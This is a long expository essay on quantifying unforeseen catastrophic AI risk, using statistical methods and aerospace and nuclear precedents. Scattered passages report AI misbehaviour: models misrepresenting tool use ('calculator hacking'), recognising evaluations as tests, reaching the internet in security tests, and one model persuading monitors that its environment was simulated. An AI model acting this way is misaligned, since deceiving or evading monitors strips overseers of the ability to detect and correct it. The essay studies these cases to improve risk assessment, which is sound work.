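Using O for observed events and I for imagined ones, the total for sudden losses is

$$R=\lambda_O\,\xi_O+\lambda_I\,\xi_I$$

Carpenter and colleagues call their estimate "process-knowable" because it covers only the risks that the process can identify. The estimate has no term for unimagined risks.

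### The terrorism precedent

The US government already makes insurers do something similar. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers have to estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one exercise, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137 explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September 2023. A light wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres north-east. Insurers have to estimate the property damage, the cost of interrupted business and the claims from workers in the area.

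The exercise shows that companies can estimate the losses from a disaster that has never happened. But as Carpenter and colleagues note, it deals mainly with losses. Dark speculation also requires the probability of the event, which is harder to estimate than losses when the event is unprecedented, and the exercise offers little help with that.

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who leads the group, has since argued to a wider audience that the federal government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks (*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, August 2026). A version limited to estimating losses would be easier to defend and would still supply some of the damage estimates missing from Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row.

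### Is it better than relying on history?

Carpenter and colleagues compare their estimate with that of an analyst who relies on the historical record and picks up imagined dangers only casually. This analyst detects an imagined danger with probability π. The average difference between the two estimates is

$$(\pi-1)\,\lambda_I\,\xi_I$$

This is negative whenever π is below 1 and the imagined loss is above zero, so the history-based analyst always comes out lower.

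The figures in this example, about AI-assisted attacks on power grids, are invented. The record contains one attack in ten years, which cost $1 billion, an average of $100 million a year. The writers imagine a much worse attack, which the underwriters expect once in 200 years at a cost of $40 billion. That adds $200 million a year, so the speculative estimate is $300 million a year. If π is 0.25, the history-based estimate is $100 million + 0.25 × $200 million, or $150 million a year.

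Carpenter and colleagues call this gap the history-based analyst's bias, but the formula measures distance from the underwriters' estimate, not from the truth. A footnote adds the assumption that the history-based analyst's estimate of the imagined losses can't be better than the speculator's, which makes it almost impossible for speculation to do worse.

Without it, the speculative estimate can easily be less accurate than the history-based one. Suppose the imagined attack really costs 80 million a year on average, so the true total is 180 million. The history-based estimate is then 30 million too low and the speculative one is 120 million too high. In this example, the speculative estimate is closer only if the imagined attack really costs more than 125 million a year. More generally, the history-based estimate is closer whenever the underwriters overestimate the imagined losses by a factor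 of more than 2/(1 + π). That threshold is never more than two, and an error of that size is easy to make for an event that has never happened.

A regulator could reasonably prefer the speculative estimate even if it is less accurate, because underestimating a catastrophe may do far more harm than overestimating it by the same amount. The regulator should then treat that estimate as a safety margin.

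Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters' errors average out to zero, so these errors make the estimate less precise without pushing it up or down. They also treat catastrophes as independent, while granting that attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new exploit, and that damage to power grids can spread to transport and finance. They think the model can accommodate such links, which seems right. An error that all underwriters share is more serious, because more rounds won't remove it.

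### Do vivid stories inflate the estimates?

There is good reason to expect such a shared error. Tversky and Kahneman showed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which leads to systematic mistakes. A detailed story about a disaster comes to mind very easily. According to support theory, a detailed description of an event also tends to seem more probable than a vague one.

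A long list can make people overestimate the total probability, just as a short one makes them underestimate what is missing. If assessors are unwilling to give any route a probability below 1 percent, a list of 100 independent routes implies at least a 63 percent chance that one or more of them happens. Most of that figure would come from how finely someone had divided the list.

Carpenter and colleagues reply that their procedure separates the people who write the stories from the underwriters who assign them probabilities. If an anxious writer produces a story about the end of the world, a calmer underwriter can still give it a probability close to zero. They derive a condition under which this separation improves the estimate. Roughly, the probabilities that underwriters assign have to fall fast enough as the stories become more exaggerated. The model does not cover whether underwriters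 would do this.

They also consider what happens if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. One inflated estimate could then push the total over a "red line", the level at which a regulator would prohibit or delay the use of AI. An analyst who had never heard the story would avoid this mistake. They find the mistake more likely in early rounds, because the model averages over the rounds within a category of risk. After twenty rounds, a single wild estimate has a weight of only one in twenty, but averaging doesn't help if all twenty estimates are too high.

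Separating writers from underwriters is useful because it stops writers from grading their own stories. Underwriters still read the stories, though, and Carpenter and colleagues want them to be "thick", with plenty of detail about causes. Detail helps an underwriter estimate the damage, but every added detail makes the exact event less probable. The chance of that particular bomb on that corner at 11 a.m. that Tuesday was practically zero. An underwriter who has to supply a probability must therefore estimate the probability of a whole class of similar attacks, and someone must decide how wide the class is. The classes must not overlap, or the total will count some catastrophes twice. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much of a story an underwriter needs to judge how severe and how frequent such events would be.

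An experiment could settle part of this by giving one group of underwriters the full story and another a two-line summary of the same class of event. If the first group gave much higher probabilities, the objection would be right, and the agency could ask underwriters to estimate probabilities from the summary and losses from the full story. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether dark speculation is worthless is to try it. Trying it would show whether the stories are useful, but checking a rate of once in 200 years would take a very long time.

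### What a longer list shows about the rest

Identifying a new scenario moves part of the risk from unimagined to imagined without changing the total. Suppose the developer in the release decision discovers a new route to failure with a probability of 0.005. The listed probability rises from 0.02 to 0.025, and u falls by 0.005. If ordinary safeguards can now catch half of these failures, as they do for other listed ones, the expected loss from full release falls by 0.25. The developer gets this reduction without knowing how large u was or how much of it is left.

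A good scenario also shows where someone could step in. Carpenter and colleagues describe a terrorist who uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. They break the story into stages, and at several of them a government or company could intervene by watching for suspicious requests to the model, checking laboratories for the materials or warning passengers. These measures might also stop attacks that nobody has described, if those attacks pass through the same stages, so an incomplete list of scenarios can still help in planning safeguards.

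The list gives much less information about how much is missing. Discovering a new route lowers u, the probability of catastrophe by an unlisted route, by the probability of that route. But if the route was easy to find and nobody had looked, the discovery may also be a reason to raise the estimate of u. A search that keeps turning up routes already on the list is more reassuring, and statisticians have ways to estimate what remains from counts of these repeats. Computer searches for conditions in which a policy fails can also lengthen a list, within the limits of the model.

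The end of a search isn't evidence that the list is complete either. In the model of Carpenter and colleagues, the agency should stop when another round would cost more than it is worth. But the value of another round depends heavily on the next catastrophe nobody has imagined, so the agency has to judge what is still missing before it can decide to stop. In practice it may stop because it has run out of money or ideas. Scenario writers also overlook events because they favour ones that resemble earlier events, are dramatic, or belong to their own field. Carpenter and colleagues recommend varied teams and audits of how the teams produce their scenarios, but accept that the teams will still miss some events.

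They also warn, consistent with the fault-tree experiments, that someone who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what is left, while someone who hasn't might assume that the unknown part is very large. An agency that improves its list could therefore get worse at estimating the risk from scenarios not on it.

Work on AI risk models more broadly has not settled how to check what the models leave out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), published by the non-profit SaferAI, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and compared two leading proposals. One estimates risk scenario by scenario, and the other sets safety thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Each covers only the scenarios or variables that someone has included. Jackson and colleagues list the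 models' scope and validation among the open questions. They argue that progress depends partly on independent evaluation and on institutions that can maintain and update risk models.

A misaligned AI system that has information about which actions its overseers have prepared for may choose one they haven't imagined, whereas listing a car's possible faults doesn't change how it fails. Terrorists can read published scenarios too. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, though this would make them harder to share and combine. Defences against the listed routes could still reduce the total risk from a misaligned system, but a larger share of the remaining risk would come from unlisted routes.

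## How much does a record without a catastrophe prove?

If an earlier deployment had failed in a way nobody had listed, and someone had noticed, the failure would be on the record. A run of deployments with no recorded failure therefore puts some upper limit on u, the probability of an unlisted failure. The limit is weaker than most people expect, and it depends on assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

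### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial has the same probability of failure, p, and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is unlikely if p is large, so the upper limit is the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

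The 3 appears because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean tests, the probability of failure per use, p, is below about 0.0003 with 95 percent confidence. If people use the system a million times, a p of 0.0003 would mean about 300 failures, and the tests can't rule that out. Ruling out more than one expected failure in a million uses would take about three million clean tests. "95 percent confidence" means that if p were above the limit, 10,000 clean tests in a row would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that p is below the limit.

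For the developer in the invented release decision, 18 clean deployments give an upper limit on u of 1 − 0.05^(1/18), or about 0.153. The shortcut 3/n is less accurate for small n and gives 0.167. Full release is best when u is below 0.028 and holding back is best when u is above 0.145, so the record does not rule out any of the three options. Two more clean deployments would lower the limit to 0.139 and rule out holding back. Showing that u is below 0.028 would take 106 clean deployments. The developer would need 88 more, which would take almost 15 years at six a year.

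### Why testing runs out

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, when regulators wanted catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

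Engineers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

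They also work out what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another t hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. To end up with even odds of a million failure-free hours, an observer must therefore start with odds close to even. In one example, the observer starts at 46 percent, and 1,000 hours of testing raise that to 50 percent.

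### Starting from a partial belief

If so much depends on the starting belief, the assessor should state it openly and claim no more than the evidence supports. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for doing this. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Here the assessor gives only a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure probability is no more than some target ε. The method then searches all the starting distributions that fit this belief and reports the worst result. With θ for the assessor's starting confidence, n clean trials and a limit b above ε, the result is

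$$P(p\le b)\;\ge\;\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

By the rule of three, a company's cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to give 95 percent confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million such miles, while one who starts out 10 percent confident needs 476 million.

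The developer's 18 clean deployments can go through the same calculation. The target here is a u of no more than 0.001, another invented figure:

| Starting confidence that u is at most 0.001 | Worst-case confidence that u is at most 0.028 | Worst-case average of u |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 0.059 |
| 50% | 62% | 0.016 |
| 90% | 94% | 0.003 |

The record adds between 4 and 12 percentage points. The last column matters more for this decision, because expected losses depend on the average of u. A developer who plans for the worst case should choose a staged release if they start at 10 percent and a full release if they start at 50 or 90 percent.

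The two worst cases come from different starting distributions. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses the worst case from one question for another will get an overly optimistic answer. They also show that if the assessor has only this partial belief, no amount of clean driving can support a limit below ε.

The method makes the assessor's starting belief explicit, but the assessor has to base that belief on other evidence. For cars, the evidence might be a thorough check of a simple braking system. The nearest equivalents for AI are evidence that a model lacks an ability needed to cause a catastrophe, or that its containment works. Without such evidence, a starting confidence about failures nobody has imagined is a guess.

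### Counting what has appeared only once

Records that do contain failures can show how often to expect new kinds. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose incidents fall into types, and type i has probability pᵢ. The probability that the next incident after n of them belongs to a type nobody has seen is, on average, the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all types. The expected number of types that appear exactly once among the n incidents is the sum of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second sum by n gives almost the first, so with N₁ for the number of types seen once,

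$$P(\text{next incident is of a new type})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}$$

If we remove one incident at random from the set, its type will be missing from the rest only if that type appeared exactly once.

If a company has 200 incident reports of 30 types, and 12 of those types have appeared only once, the probability that the next report is of a new type is about 12/200, or 6 percent. The company should therefore expect about three new types in the next 50 reports, and it can make this estimate without being able to describe them.

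The estimate covers frequency, not severity. Two companies with identical counts would both get 6 percent, even if every unseen type at one is a formatting error and one report in 10,000 at the other will be a catastrophe. The second company would probably see no sign of the catastrophe in its first 200 reports. Calculating an expected loss requires multiplying the 6 percent by the average damage from types that have never occurred, and that number is missing from Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row.

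The result also depends on how the company sorts its reports. If it splits broad types into narrow ones, more of them will appear only once and the estimate will rise. And the method fails for the developer with 18 clean deployments. If "nothing went wrong" counts as a type seen 18 times, N₁ is zero and so is the estimated chance of a surprise, which is far too confident. (The imprecise Dirichlet model, which comes up later, gives a range instead.)

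### Forecasting rare behaviour from tests

The rule of three treats every clean test alike, but some clean tests are near misses. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a question that got a safe answer might get a dangerous one on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. The method has four steps:

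1. For each test question, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Near the top, the points tend to fall on a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of questions expected in deployment. This gives a forecast for the most dangerous of those questions.

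When the study used 900 questions to forecast risk across 90,000, 86 percent of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Its longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test. Across the misuse experiments, the forecast for the most dangerous question was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. The study also found that total risk can be high even when no single question is very dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many questions.

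*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare events with fewer samples. The method is to make an unsafe version of a model, sample its answers and reweight them by how likely the original model was to give them. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 samples from the original model without an unsafe answer would show only that the probability of one is below 60 in 10,000.

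In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If a tenth of prompts reach a first level of severity, a tenth of those reach a second and a tenth of those reach a third, the probability of reaching the third level is one in a thousand. This can be estimated without relying on blind sampling to find such prompts. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often 12 models produce extremely long answers and how often ten of those models get stuck repeating text. They caution that the probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

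*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will behave badly. The company takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write it instead. It then counts 20 kinds of bad behaviour and compares their rates with those after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by factors of ten or more.

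*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives a more mixed picture. For large changes, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual tests did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, though, it was no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Its largest miss for that model was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

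Most of this work improves estimates for failures that someone has already named, but OpenAI also searches its replays for new kinds of misbehaviour. It reports that such a search would have caught calculator hacking before release, and that this was the only new misalignment it found in the traffic it studied. This is evidence about unlisted failures, but only those that are fairly common and show up in a single answer. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays.

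Few other tests are designed to find unknown risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for risks defined in advance, while two addressed unknown unknowns. Most of the benchmarks also reduced safety to a pass rate, which people can easily mistake for a probability of harm in real use.

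### When the trials are not alike

All these methods assume that future trials will resemble past ones. The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, and AI deployments often aren't. Models from one developer share training data, methods and safeguards, so a flaw in one is likely to be in the others. If the developer's 18 deployments were really six groups of three, and each group would have succeeded or failed as a whole, the record would contain six independent trials and the upper limit on u would rise from 0.153 to 0.39. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be correlated, but the assessor still has to say how likely the correlation is.

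The system also changes. Zhao and colleagues consider a company whose first version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed, and which now wants to make the same claim for an update. If the company is certain that the update is no worse, it needs no more testing. If it is 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million more clean miles, and if it is 80 percent sure, about 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed. AI developers release new models every few months and hope that they will behave differently, at least in being more capable. The developer calls its 18 deployments "comparable", but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that software engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two products are, and the same is true of AI models.

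Conditions can also change between testing and deployment. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, warn that tests in simulation can understate risk because the simulation differs from the real world. Jones and colleagues assume that questions in deployment come from the same distribution as questions in testing, and admit that attackers may adapt. Models can also tell tests from real use. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recognised traditional evaluations as tests almost 100 percent of the time, but labelled only 5.1 percent of the company's replays as tests, about the same rate as for real conversations.

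### Would anyone have seen the failure?

A record is clean if nobody noticed a failure, even if one occurred. If people notice a share c of failures, a clean record limits c × u rather than u. With c at one half, the developer's limit of 0.153 becomes 0.31. For unlisted failures, c may be much lower because nobody knows what to look for. As c approaches zero, the record stops limiting u.

Anthropic's search for the break-ins described above shows how hard it is to know c. An AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed the fourth incident because the search left out a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude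 then reviewed. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding the same four again is reassuring, as repeats are in Turing and Good's method, but it doesn't justify dividing three by 481 million and claiming a failure rate below one in 100 million. About 98 percent of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they didn't test what a model does when it has access. The search also covered only one kind of failure, which Anthropic already knew about, and a model from the same family judged the flagged cases.

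The same investigation showed that the reasoning behind a failure can make it harder to detect. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that can block an action in progress caught them reliably. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries Anthropic most. These monitors accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. In a case like this, c is lowest for the worst failure, so an average detection rate would be misleading.

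More computing power doesn't solve this problem. Revisiting their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that faster machines had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt was then whether the test equipment worked and would recognise a failure. Even when someone notices a failure, poor records can mislead assessors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that when logs count a car's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers, assessors who try to use them cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

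### Survivors always see a clean record

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Let q be the probability that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and k the probability that such a catastrophe leaves no one to look back on it. If there are still observers, the probability that they see a clean record is

$$\frac{1-q}{1-qk}$$

When k is 0, this probability is 1 − q, so a clean record is ordinary evidence that q is low. When k is 1, the probability is 1 whatever q is, because everyone who can look back sees a clean record, even in a very dangerous world. The record is then no evidence about q. When k is 0.9, the probability is 0.91 if q is one half and 0.999 if q is 1 percent, a difference too small to tell the two apart.

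The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that this goes too far. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed the other outcome but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. The formula assumes that observers exist, although they are more likely to exist if q is low. Leslie's reasoning seems right for people who were alive before the danger began and had some estimate of it, as most people now worried about AI were. It is less clearly right for dangers in the distant past, before anyone now alive could have formed an estimate.

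The dispute matters less for AI than it might seem, because the record is short. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, ten years without an AI catastrophe show only that the yearly probability is below about 26 percent. For most of those years, no AI system could have caused a catastrophe.

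## How much should an estimate be raised because the analysis may be wrong?

Any limit on risk is only as good as the reasoning behind it, and that reasoning may contain a mistake nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out how much difference this makes when the stated risk is very small. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability on condition that its own argument is sound. Readers need the probability without that condition. Write r for the stated risk, f for the chance that the argument is flawed, and h for the probability of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then

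$$(1-f)\,r+f\,h$$

An analysis might put the risk of disaster at 10⁻⁶ when there is a 10⁻³ chance that its argument is flawed and a 10⁻² chance of disaster if it is. The possible flaw then adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, ten times the stated risk, for a total of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the analysts refined their model and lowered the stated risk to 10⁻¹², the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

The correction raises the estimate here because almost any probability is higher than one in a million. With the same two inputs, an estimate of 10 percent would hardly change, and one near 100 percent would fall slightly. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster as "very far from tiny", so the flaw term matters mainly when a developer claims that the risk from its model is very low.

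### Where the two extra numbers come from

Ord and colleagues gauge the chance that an analysis is flawed by looking at how often experts make mistakes in other fields. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but by one estimate they would retract between 100 and 1,000 in every 100,000 if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it.

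Small chances of error also add up over a long argument. One safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk.

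The case for the collider's safety contained a flaw. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but overlooked that any surviving observers would see such a record, however likely a catastrophe was. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year, so the mistake had not hidden a danger.

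Nobody has comparable data on the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this and instead calculate how low that probability would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs must then stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent, and they think it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who co-wrote the collider's black-hole analysis spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough for that figure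 to describe the total risk.

The missing input is again the catch-all, in this case the probability of disaster given that the analysis is wrong somehow. Barnard asked for its equivalent, the probability of heads given "something else". The probability of disaster depends on what counts as a flaw. If every arithmetic slip counts, flaws are common but mostly harmless. This broad definition would also include the flaws METR found when it repeatedly rejected Anthropic's arguments but accepted the conclusions. Someone who takes the frequency of flaws from retractions and then imagines the worst possible flaw will overstate the risk, because the frequency and the severity describe different kinds of flaws.

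Analysts can shrink the flaw term without knowing either input exactly by adding arguments that fail independently. The case that black holes made at CERN would be harmless rests on three arguments. Physicists expect any such black hole to evaporate. If it didn't, it probably couldn't shed its electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays and survived them. If that argument also failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 percent chance of a flaw, would all fail in only one case in a million. Anthropic's four lines of evidence about misalignment give much less protection, because they can all fail together.

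Ord and colleagues apply their argument to itself. If their method has a 90 percent chance of being wrong and a 10 percent chance of correctly raising an estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, the estimate should still rise to about 10⁻⁷. This is a good reply to doubts about the formula, but it doesn't address doubts about the inputs.

### NASA's margins

Engineers can avoid guessing the inputs if they have enough old estimates to compare with what happened. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, tried this for NASA. They recommend adding a margin to the calculated risk of a new system, as a multiple of that risk:

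| Margin | Conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or equivalent, with risk no longer falling | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | US Delta rocket, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | New technology, with moderate time pressure or with safety put first | US Atlas rocket, first 75 flights |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Space Shuttle, first 75 flights |
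| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond experience, extreme time pressure, safety well behind | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, first 75 flights |

A margin of 4 means multiplying the calculated risk by 5. The guidelines are based on data and some judgement. For example, Delta's total early risk was about equal to its known risk, which would justify no margin.

Risk estimates can differ widely, as they did for the Space Shuttle. In 1982 one firm used engineering judgement to put the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later another firm, which made more use of data, estimated about 1 in 35. After *Challenger* broke up in 1986, Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. NASA later reconstructed the risk of earlier flights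 using its most complete risk model, which included the lessons of both fatal accidents, and estimated 1 in 12 for the first flight.

The 1982 estimate was therefore too low by a factor of at least 83, and no margin in the table would have been large enough to correct it. Benjamin and colleagues instead got their factor of five by taking the modern model, resetting the two dangers that had caused the accidents to much lower probabilities, and comparing the totals. They estimate that a thorough analysis before the *Challenger* flight would have been too low by that factor, and they warn against applying the margins to less complete analyses.

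Before *Challenger*, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of such a run is about 12 percent, so NASA had been lucky but not extraordinarily so. By the formula behind the rule of three, those 24 flights rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 1 in 9. Benjamin and colleagues partly blame NASA's mistake on overconfidence from earlier successes.

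Before the accidents, engineers knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, as they did on *Challenger*, and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, as it did on *Columbia* in 2003. The Shuttle factor mostly measures how much people underestimated listed dangers, so it is only indirect evidence about dangers nobody has listed.

How quickly a margin can shrink is also unclear. Benjamin and colleagues fit a smooth curve in which total risk halves about every 40 flights. But *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), the source of the reconstruction, found that the risk fell in steps. It barely declined over the first 25 flights, and the large drops came after engineers had learned from accidents what to fix. If that pattern is general, experience without failures does not justify a smaller margin unless people use it to find and correct faults.

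The developer in the invented release decision could use the table by treating the whole margin as unlisted risk. With listed failures at 0.02, a margin of 1 gives a u of 0.02, and full release is best. Margins of 2 and 4 give 0.04 and 0.08, which favour a staged release. A margin of 9 gives 0.18, and the developer should hold the model back. The choice then depends on how rushed the project was and how new the technology is, both of which outsiders can at least investigate.

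### The nuclear record

Nuclear engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often accidents will happen. They list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate the probability of each and add up the probabilities. Reactors have now run for thousands of reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), so these estimates can be compared with the actual accident record.

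The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three core melts up to 2012 (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), which is about one in 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. Two of the three occurred in the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction.

Some later calculations gave much lower figures. According to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the owner of the Fukushima plant had estimated that core damage would occur about once in a million reactor-years at full power. The calculation covered only events inside the plant, so it left out earthquakes and tsunamis. It also treated each reactor separately and assumed that a reactor without power could draw some from the one next to it. In 2011 a tsunami cut off power to several reactors at once.

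Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, shows how much it can matter to assume that failures are independent. The Fukushima complex had 13 backup generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues more generally that the standard calculation is biased downwards because it cannot capture the link between the event that starts an accident and the failure of the protections against it.

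Analysts disagree about the observed rate of meltdowns, partly because they differ on whether to count Fukushima as one accident or three and on which smaller meltdowns to include. Raju leaves out experimental reactors, while *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) includes some. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* extends the count to the end of 2021.

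| Count | Core-damage accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues, Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, Fukushima as one | 10 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,450 |
| Visualizing Energy, Fukushima as one | 10 | Over 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

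Raju counts the three Fukushima reactors separately because each contributed its own operating years to the total. This is right for estimating how many cores will melt per reactor-year. But the three meltdowns had one cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three for judging how certain that rate is. Counting them as one would change Raju's rate by only a third, and the highest rate in the table is about 3.5 times the lowest. Manufacturers' estimates for three newer designs, between one and about seven in ten million reactor-years, are hundreds of times below the lowest observed rate.

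Raju finds the manufacturers' estimates almost impossible to reconcile with the accidents even if safety improves exponentially over time, which addresses the possible objection that new reactors are safer than the old ones in the record. In a simpler model with a constant accident rate, Raju calculates a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate is as low as one in ten million. The chance that the model is inadequate is vastly larger than that, which is the weakness Ord and colleagues describe. But we don't need anything close to that precision to conclude that the estimates are too low for the reactors in the record.

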